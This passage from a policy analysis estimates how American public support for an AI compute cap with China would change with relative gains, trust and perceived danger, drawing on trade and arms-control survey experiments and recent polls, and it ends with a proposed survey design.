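People would accept a loss of compute only if they thought it made them safer. Suppose a cap gives each country a safety benefit of 10, and the lost compute costs the United States 6 and China 1. The United States then gains 4 and China gains 9. An American who subtracts k for each unit China gains would value the cap at 4 − 9k, and should support it if k is below 4/9, or about 0.44.

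All of these numbers are invented, and Americans disagree most about the benefit. If the benefit is B and the costs stay the same, the value is (B − 6) − k(B − 1).

| Safety benefit to each country | Net effect on the United States | Net effect on China | Who supports the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −1 | People with a k above 6 |
| 4 | −2 | +3 | Only people who are glad when China gains |
| 8 | +2 | +7 | People with a k below 0.29 |
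| 10 | +4 | +9 | People with a k below 0.44 |
| 20 | +14 | +19 | People with a k below 0.74 |
| 50 | +44 | +49 | People with a k below 0.90 |

The same cap can therefore look lose-lose, win-lose or win-win. Someone who sees no danger thinks that both countries lose. Someone who puts the benefit between 1 and 6 thinks that China wins and the United States loses, and someone who puts it above 6 thinks that both win. A person with a k of 0.6 would reject the cap at a benefit of 10, even though both countries would win, but would support it at any benefit above 13.5. A person with a k of 1 would reject it at any benefit, because the United States always does 5 worse than China.

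Laboratory games give a rough idea of where the average person might stand. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the average player puts a weight of 0.467 on being behind, so the cap is worth 4 − 0.467 × 5, or 1.7, and this player would support it. With the weight of 0.727 from interactive games, the cap is worth only 0.4. To support the cap, the first player would need to believe its benefit is at least 8.3, and the second at least 9.6. Both calculations assume that people compare the two countries' gains. Someone who compares totals would still see the United States ahead under most caps.

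An American who agrees that the cap would leave the United States better off by 4, but rejects it to keep China from gaining 9, is making a costly relative-gains choice, giving up 44 cents for each dollar denied to China. The guess in an earlier section was that between one in twenty and one in four Americans would give up about 15 cents, and fewer should be willing to give up 44. So most opponents of a cap would probably be people who doubt the danger, or doubt that a cap would reduce it.

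The September 2026 Politico poll fits this guess, because more Americans saw a real possibility of disaster than were willing to risk falling behind. Someone can believe a disaster is possible and still doubt that a particular agreement would prevent it.

### Which experiment fits which cap?

Each of the caps resembles a different experiment, and none of the matches is close.

| Cap | If only compute counts | If the danger is large enough | Nearest evidence |
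|---|---|---|---|
| Both halve their compute | Lose-lose | Win-win | Gadarian and McDowell on trade wars; Brutger and Rathbun on equal concessions |
| China grows to 30 | China wins, no change for the United States | Win-win | Yeung and Quek on removing import limits; Nguyen and colleagues on China catching up |
| Equal ceiling of 15 | The United States loses, no change for China | Win-win | Brutger and Rathbun on unequal concessions; polls on equal arms treaties |
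| Limits on China alone | The United States keeps its compute, China loses | Win-lose | Yeung and Quek on imposing import limits; polls on chip exports |

In Gadarian and McDowell's smallest trade war, the United States lost five times as much as China. Halving both countries' compute stocks would have roughly the same proportions, since the United States would give up 30 units and China 7.5. Republicans on average supported sanctions like these, but the sanctions were meant to punish unfair trade. A cap isn't a punishment, so that support probably wouldn't carry over. Brutger and Rathbun's work is more helpful, because Americans rated equal concessions the fairest and one of the examples measured concessions in percentages. "Both sides cut by half" would sound equal in the same way, even though the United States would give up four times as much.

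Letting China grow to 30 is the closest match to Yeung and Quek's win-win trade deal, for which average support fell but stayed above neutral. Support could fall more for a cap that visibly lets China catch up, since a forecast of China overtaking the United States removed most of the net support for trade in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

Equal ceilings are popular in arms control, but the United States and Russia both had large arsenals before they signed New START. An equal ceiling of 15 would take 45 units from the United States and none from China, and Americans dislike trade deals in which their country gives up more than the other side. The cap would probably poll well if described as "the same limit for both countries" and lose support once people learned how much each country had to start with. People who thought the danger was small would see an American loss and a Chinese gain,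 which most of Mutz and Kim's respondents rejected.

The evidence on whether Americans would support limits on China alone is mixed. In Yeung and Quek's experiment, support for import limits on China fell by 8.2 percentage points when respondents read that Chinese citizens would lose more than Americans gained. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 8% of the time. Yet most Americans would ban AI chip sales to China. Their reluctance to hurt Chinese citizens may not extend to advanced technology, or they may not see a chip ban as hurting anyone.

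### From 60% support to 49%

A rough forecast in percentages has to rely on a trade experiment by Yeung and Quek, in which support fell by 10.7 points. If 60% of Americans supported a cap when they knew nothing about who would gain more, the same fall would leave about 49% supporting a cap that left China relatively better off. The 95% interval for the fall is about 2 to 20 points, which gives a range of 40% to 58%.

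The cap would therefore be about as likely to keep its majority as to lose it. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the chance of support falling below half would be about 57%. Forecasts based on other evidence are quite different.

| Source of the fall | Fall in support | What remains of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed country gains more from trade (2018) | 5.9 points | 54% |
| China gains more from trade (2018) | 10.7 points | 49% |
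| Pollster raises China's AI leadership (2024) | 16 points | 44% |
| Nuclear freeze gives the Soviets an advantage (1982) | 42 points | 18% |

The prediction depends far more on which earlier result we compare the cap to than on the sampling error within any one experiment. The 1982 result is the closest in subject, since it concerned an agreement to limit a dangerous technology, but many people may have seen a Soviet advantage as a threat to their own safety. A cap that left the United States well ahead, but by a smaller margin, shouldn't reduce support as much.

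The starting figure is also uncertain. Support for a compute cap could easily be 50% or 75%, depending on what the question mentions, and at 75% the cap would keep its majority in every row except the last. Some respondents would already have assumed that China would benefit, so the starting figure could already include part of the fall in support. But the trade experiment gave people a single sentence about China's gains, while a real treaty would be debated for months, with opponents repeating the point and supporters answering it.

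### When people think China is already ahead

These calculations assume that people know the United States has more compute. But Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans think China is more advanced in AI as think the United States is. Someone who thinks China has 60 units and the United States has 15 would expect an equal ceiling to take 45 from China and nothing from the United States.

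In the worked example, this person would assign the cost of 6 to China and 1 to the United States. The cap would be worth 9 − 4k, which is positive for any k below 2.25. Nearly everyone with this belief should support the cap, and a stronger wish to stay level with China would not lead them to reject it. The belief also makes it less attractive to let the weaker country catch up slowly, because an equal ceiling would close the gap at once.

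Pew Research Center found that women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41% against 31%) and less likely to think the United States was (7% against 18%). Women were also less likely to consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important (36% against 50%). Both results suggest that women would object less than men to a cap that narrowed the American lead, although no survey has tested this.

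An opponent of the cap could change many minds by publicizing the estimate that the United States has seven times as much compute as China. Supporters might hesitate to cite this estimate, but it might also help them. The experiment on China overtaking the United States suggests that believing China leads can make people warier of any agreement with it, so correcting that belief might make them more open to a cap.

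People also have to decide whether to compare the U.S. lead under a cap with today's lead or with the future lead without a cap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If both stocks in the example grew that fast, the United States would have 150 units after a year and China 37.5, a gap of 112.5. A freeze at 60 and 15 would keep the gap at 45, which is the same as today but 60% smaller than it would be in a year without the freeze.

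Some experts make the second comparison. NIPP (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He points out that a limit on training compute would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. If both countries had the same training limit, China might need only months to catch up. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, so for most of that time neither country would have a lead in training.

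Because people are loss averse, whether they see a change as a loss can matter more than k. Yeung and Quek mention a related theory as one possible explanation of their results. Suppose an American counts the lost compute double, as a loss, and counts safety as an ordinary gain. The cap is then worth 10 − 12 − 9k, so they would oppose it even if they didn't care about China's gains. If they instead expect a disaster without the cap, safety is an avoided loss, and its value also doubles, from 10 to 20. The cap is then worth 20 − 12 − 9k, and they would support it if their k is below 0.89. Rousseau's results on gains and losses are consistent with this.

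### Which predictions are firm?

The findings most firmly predict that support for a cap would fall if Americans heard that it favoured China. A trade experiment, a poll on AI and a poll on nuclear weapons all found this drop, using different methods and in different decades. It is also fairly safe to expect more support for a cap with equal terms than for one that openly allows China more. Americans prefer equal concessions in trade to larger American ones, and every arms proposal with large majority support either set equal limits or did not specify limits.

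Republicans would probably support a cap less than Democrats would, since they care more about American leadership in AI and react more strongly when a text names China. Their support might also fall more than Democrats' if they heard that the cap favoured China. The trade experiment suggested that it would, but included too few Republicans to settle the question.

The prediction that perceived danger matters more than rivalry rests mostly on arithmetic. It follows from the formula if people disagree more about the danger than about k. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it for a compute cap. The forecast of 49% is a guess, and its range of 40% to 58% is too narrow because it leaves out the chance that trade is the wrong comparison.

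How Americans would rank the different caps is also a guess. Halving both countries' compute stocks might be more popular than an equal ceiling because it preserves the ratio and looks like an equal sacrifice, or less popular because "the same limit for both" is easier to understand. Letting China grow could be the most popular option, because the United States gives up nothing it already has, or the least popular, because China visibly catches up.

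## Where do the findings fail to carry over to compute caps?

The forecast that support would fall from 60% to 49% treats a compute cap like a trade deal with China. Some differences between the two should make the fall larger than 10.7 points, and others should make it smaller.

### Compute is a source of power

Yeung and Quek told respondents about the welfare of Chinese citizens, but extra compute would go mostly to Chinese companies and the Chinese state, which could use it for weapons or cyberattacks as well as ordinary business. Americans would therefore probably object more to extra Chinese compute than to gains in citizens' welfare, which would lower support for a cap.

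Many Americans treat technology as an exception in trade with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only 34% wanted to cut trade significantly if this raised costs for consumers, but 68% wanted to stop American companies from selling China sensitive high-tech products. At least 34% therefore supported the technology restriction but not the broader cut. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because only the trade question mentioned a cost.

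In the survey behind Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026), 88% named technology and innovation as a factor in China's global influence, slightly more than named its economy or military (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*). In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) found that voters worried most about cyberattacks and economic dependence in relations with China. Someone who expects more Chinese compute to lead to more cyberattacks has a reason to oppose the cap even if their k is zero.

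### A cap protects both countries

In a trade deal, China's gain is income that Americans don't share. By contrast, much of what China would gain from a cap is protection from a disaster that would also hurt Americans, and many people may not count that as a Chinese gain.

In the previous section's example, each country gets a safety benefit of 10, while the United States loses 6 from reduced compute and China loses 1. An American who counts all of these effects values the cap at 4 − 9k and supports it if k is below 0.44. An American who ignores China's safety benefit sees China as losing 1 and values the cap at 4 + k, which is positive for anyone who minds Chinese gains. Others may object that the United States gives up 5 more than China does. They would value the cap at 4 − 5k and support it if k is below 0.8. The cap is easier to accept under either of these views than under the full formula.

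Climate agreements are a closer parallel to compute caps than trade is. Quek and Yeung describe an experiment by Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve that asked people in four rich democracies, including the United States, to choose between pairs of climate treaties. Support was higher when more countries took part and when those countries accounted for more of the world's emissions. People seem to want rivals inside such an agreement. But joining also imposes costs on a country, so the result could also come from people who want other countries to gain less.

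The push towards support would come mainly from Democrats. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 66% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans thought it very important to work with China on issues of common concern.

### Americans would give up something they have

Yeung and Quek's win-win deal only added to what Americans had. Halving both countries' compute, or setting an equal ceiling, would take something away, so loss aversion should lower support. This difference matters much less for a cap that holds US compute at its current level while China's grows, because that cap takes nothing away today.

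The loss may also feel remote, because a handful of companies own most American compute and few voters would notice if those companies had less. It would feel less remote if opponents linked it to jobs or retirement savings. Nobody seems to have tested whether Americans think of the country's compute as theirs.

### The benefit is uncertain, and China might cheat

The trade vignettes stated as a fact that both countries would gain. Nobody can promise that about a cap, partly because China might secretly break it. Suppose that cheating would destroy the safety benefit, so the United States would lose 6, and that China would gain 5 from its hidden compute. If an American puts the chance of cheating at q, the cap is worth:

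(1 − q) × (4 − 9k) + q × (−6 − 5k)

When k is zero, this comes to 4 − 10q, so even someone indifferent to China's gains rejects the cap if they think the chance of cheating is above 40%. When k is 0.2, the threshold is about 24%. Most people in the America's New Majority poll did not trust China to comply with limits on AI, so a cap without convincing inspections could fail even if most people were unconcerned about the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

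Experiments on the trade war show how much people care whether the other side keeps its promises. In *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, Americans preferred to keep existing sanctions until China had made its promised concessions, while Chinese respondents approved more of conceding when the United States lifted sanctions immediately. Each public wanted the other country to move early, which would complicate any cap that takes effect in stages. Quek and Yeung also cite Schweinberger's finding that accusations of broken trade promises reduced support for cooperation in both countries.

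Quek and Yeung's 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Approval of American tariff cuts was 19 points lower when China made no cuts in return than when it matched them, nearly twice the drop in the 2018 experiment. But China refused openly in this scenario, and secret cheating might anger people more.

### Few people know what compute is

No pollster seems to have measured how many Americans know what compute is. Trade is much more familiar, yet Guisinger (2020) reports in *Trade Policy is Back in the News* that most voters in a 2010 survey could not name their country's main trading partner, which was Canada. In her experiments, telling people that it was Canada and not China reduced their support for limits on trade. Learning which country has more compute could change opinions of a cap just as easily, in either direction.

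Unfamiliarity also affects what people assume before they read anything. Huang, Silver and Clancy (2025), in *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans*, found that 46% thought China benefited more than the United States from their trade, while 25% thought both benefited equally and 10% thought the United States benefited more. Suppose that 46% of Yeung and Quek's respondents already assumed China would gain more from the deal they read about. The added sentence would have told them nothing new, and the whole drop would have come from the other 54%:

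10.7 ÷ 0.54 = 19.8 percentage points

Few people can have a settled belief about who would gain more from a compute cap. If almost everyone learns this from the survey question, support might fall by about 20 points, from 60% to 40%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people who vaguely suspect that China will gain more may still react when someone confirms it.

### Americans like China more than in 2021, but less than in 2018

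Researchers ran the main trade experiments between 2013 and 2021, and attitudes to China have changed a great deal since. Those attitudes reached a low point in 2023 or 2024, depending on the survey, and then improved.

| Attitude | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call China an enemy (Pew Research Center) | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| Prefer friendly cooperation to limiting China's power (Chicago Council) | 40% | 53% | 57% |
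| Average feeling towards China, from 0 to 100 (Chicago Council) | 26 | 35 | 39 |

The 2026 figures come from *Americans’ views of China improve slightly* (2026) and Kafura’s *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026). In Third Way’s May 2026 poll, 69% of voters wanted to work with China where the two countries’ interests align. Sagatelova and Guha report that this was more than double the share who said something similar three years earlier. However, the alternative was to try to stop China "at every turn", which few people would choose. Clancy (2026) points out in *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* that feelings remain cold overall.

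The older experiments may overstate or understate today's objection to Chinese gains, depending on when each took place. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026) puts the share with a favourable view at 27%, nearly double the 2023 figure but still well below the 38% of 2018, when Yeung and Quek ran their experiment. If the polls are comparable, Yeung and Quek's estimate of the objection could be too small for today. Nguyen and colleagues surveyed Americans in the winter of 2020–21, when feelings were colder than they are now, so the extra drop they found when they named China may have shrunk. Mutz and Kim never named the partner country, so changing attitudes to China should affect their results least.

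Even if Americans lost all hostility toward China and came to see it as just another country, the forecast would rise only from 49% to 54%, the figure based on an unnamed partner.

The parties are also increasingly divided, which the averages don't show. In 2025, 66% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans preferred cooperation, the widest gap since the Chicago Council on Global Affairs first asked the question in 2006. Democrats' support for banning high-tech sales fell from 78% to 56% in one year, while Republicans' support held at 83%. According to EconoTimes, Republicans in the autumn 2026 survey were uncomfortable with the prospect of China matching American power, and Democrats were divided about it. Republicans would probably resist an equal cap because of that discomfort, even if the cap looked fair.

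### What leaders could change

Survey experiments usually record what people think before politicians have argued about the subject, but most Americans would hear about a real cap and the president's opinion of it at the same time.

Guisinger measured how much that can matter by surveying 1,000 Americans in November 2017, just before and just after Donald Trump's first visit to China as president. In the second round, everyone read a passage from a speech in which Trump praised "new fair trade deals that benefit the United States and our partners", then answered the same question as before about how trade affects American jobs.

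| | Said trade benefits US employment, before | After | Average change on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 38% | 68% | +1.06 |
| Democrats | 31% | 18% | −0.31 |

Independents moved up by 0.33. The passage described a win-win policy, the kind that Republicans in Mutz and Kim's experiment liked less than a policy that hurt the partner. It seems to have won over many Republicans because it came from their own president. However, there was no control group, and news coverage of the trip may have changed some minds between the two rounds.

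In a second experiment, Guisinger reminded some respondents that Trump had promised 45% tariffs on Chinese goods but returned with investment deals instead. Others read about similar reversals on Japan or South Korea, which had mattered far less in the campaign. Republicans approved of Trump about equally in all three versions, while Democrats approved less after reading about China. Only about 330 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small penalty among Republicans.

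People did not always respond to trade messages along party lines in this way. In 2014, Guisinger showed some people an advertisement in which the Republican John McCain argued for free trade, and it improved beliefs about trade among Democrats as well as Republicans. She and Elizabeth Saunders argue that messages persuade people across parties only while the parties' supporters largely agree on the issue. Democrats and Republicans still agree about some limits on AI, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. The first prominent politicians to take a position on a cap could therefore persuade supporters of both parties, but after that each party's supporters might listen mainly to their own politicians. Trump's opposition to an AI slowdown suggests that Republicans would be led to oppose a cap.

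Among people who saw the McCain advertisement, 36% said that trade benefits American employment, compared with 30% of the others, but their support for new import limits did not fall. People can accept that a policy has benefits and still not want it, so convincing Americans that a cap would make them safer might not win their support for it.

There are also limits to how far a president can shift public opinion. Trump took a friendlier line on China after meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, but two months later his most loyal supporters had not followed him. Kafura reports that 63% of Republicans who identified with the MAGA movement still wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

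*Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* argues that a president with a hawkish reputation can more easily win support for arms reductions, and the same may be true of a compute cap. Quek and Yeung suggest that politicians could present an end to the trade war as a way to strengthen the United States in its competition with China, and that this argument would persuade Republicans most if Republican politicians made it, but they did not test the idea. Their 2023 vignettes named no president and were set in 2025 to avoid current politics. In seven of the eight versions, a majority of Americans approved of how their country had handled the situation. Those majorities show what the public would accept before a partisan fight begins.

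### Would senators think like the public?

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats in recent decades, so a compute treaty would need support from Republican senators, whose voters are the most concerned about Chinese power. Kafura's figures imply that at most about 45% of Republicans preferred cooperation with China in July 2026.

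Researchers know little about whether legislators weigh relative gains as the public does, because nobody seems to have shown both groups the same unequal deal. The experiments that Quek and Yeung review instead test whether officials respond to public opinion. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. Peez and Bethke found that American foreign policy practitioners became more supportive of increasing sanctions after seeing polls that showed strong public support for doing so. Officials who follow the polls might behave like the public even if their own preferences differ.

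The Senate's 1972 vote for Henry Jackson's amendment is more direct evidence about senators. The majority judged an agreement between rivals by comparing the two sides' numbers, although the vote does not show how much they would have given up for equality.

Some legislators may now care more about competition with China than their voters do. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs expects the public's turn towards cooperation to trouble congressional Democrats who have made this competition a large part of their agenda. Governments can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties by making an agreement that both houses approve by ordinary majorities, as they did for the SALT I limits on missiles. Such an agreement would need fewer Republican votes, but a later president could find it easier to leave.

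### From answers to votes

Americans would not vote directly on a compute cap, since the United States holds no national referendums. Their stated views on a cap would affect policy mainly through presidential and congressional elections, and evidence from trade suggests that this link is weak.

Guisinger used a survey of 36,501 Americans from the 2006 midterm elections to compare people's policy views with their reported votes. Agreeing instead of disagreeing with an incumbent changed the probability of voting for that incumbent by 30 percentage points on withdrawal from Iraq, but by only 5 on the Central American Free Trade Agreement. Just 31% knew how their senators had voted on the agreement. Similarly, many people could express a clear opinion about a compute cap in a survey while few act on it, unless AI became as prominent as the Iraq war was then.

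This comparison tests whether opinions affect votes, not whether people who reject an unequal deal in a vignette would also reject a real one. A real deal comes up amid other news, and few people read a neutral sentence about China's share. The vignette therefore probably makes the relative gain more noticeable than a campaign would, unless opponents make it their main argument.

Hypothetical questions can also exaggerate how much people will pay. The share of Republicans who would cut trade with China even at a cost to consumers fell from 77% in 2021 to 57% in 2025, while the share who wanted to limit China's power fell only from 71% to 63%. Their attitude to China therefore explains only part of the change. Consumer prices rose sharply in those years, which may have made the cost seem more real.

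### The missing experiment

An experiment on compute caps would need to vary one feature at a time. Four features matter most, and researchers could test two versions of each.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The United States has four times as much compute as China | It has twice as much |
| Result of the cap | The United States has twice as much | Both have the same |
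| Verification | Inspectors check large data centres in both countries | Each government reports its own compute |
| Danger without a cap | Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% | They put it at 20% |

Researchers have to vary the starting point and the result separately. Suppose a cap leaves the United States with twice China's compute. Respondents who read that the United States starts with four times as much would see the lead cut in half, while those who read that it starts with twice as much would see no change. If both groups like the cap equally, people care about where the two countries end up. If the first group likes it less, people mind losing part of the lead. Researchers should set the scenario a few years in the future so that they don't have to give anyone false information about today's compute.

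Each person would read one combination and rate the cap from 0 to 6. Answers on this kind of scale have a standard deviation of about 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points at the usual 5% standard, researchers need this many people in each of the two groups they compare:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 700

A sample of 1,400 people is enough to estimate all four average effects, even with 16 combinations of features, because 700 people read each version of every feature. Learning how the features interact, for example whether a greater danger makes people mind China's gains less, takes more people. To detect a difference of 0.3 between two effects, researchers need four times as many, or about 5,600. The larger sample is worthwhile because the prediction that fear of AI can outweigh rivalry depends on this interaction.

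Ratings would still only show whether people like a cap less when China does better. To find out whether they would give up American compute to prevent that, researchers should also offer a choice between two caps that reduce the danger equally. One leaves the United States with 40 units of compute and China with 30. The other leaves China with 15 and the United States with less than 40, with the U.S. amount varied across respondents.

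| US compute under the stricter cap | American sacrifice | Chinese gain prevented | Who chooses the stricter cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 15 | People with a k above 0.07 |
| 36 | 4 | 15 | People with a k above 0.27 |
| 32 | 8 | 15 | People with a k above 0.53 |

The share who choose the stricter cap at each price estimates how many Americans have a k above that level. With 700 people at each price, a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about three points. Researchers should also ask how safe people think each cap would make the United States, because someone who thinks the stricter cap is safer could choose it with a k of zero. They could also repeat the choice with a friendly country in place of China to see how much the answers depend on the rival.

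To bring the answers closer to real behaviour, researchers could invite respondents to sign letters to their senators for or against the cap, and then send those letters. They could also show some respondents arguments from Democratic and Republican politicians first. If these arguments changed support more than the ratio did, who sponsors the cap would matter more than exactly how it divides compute.
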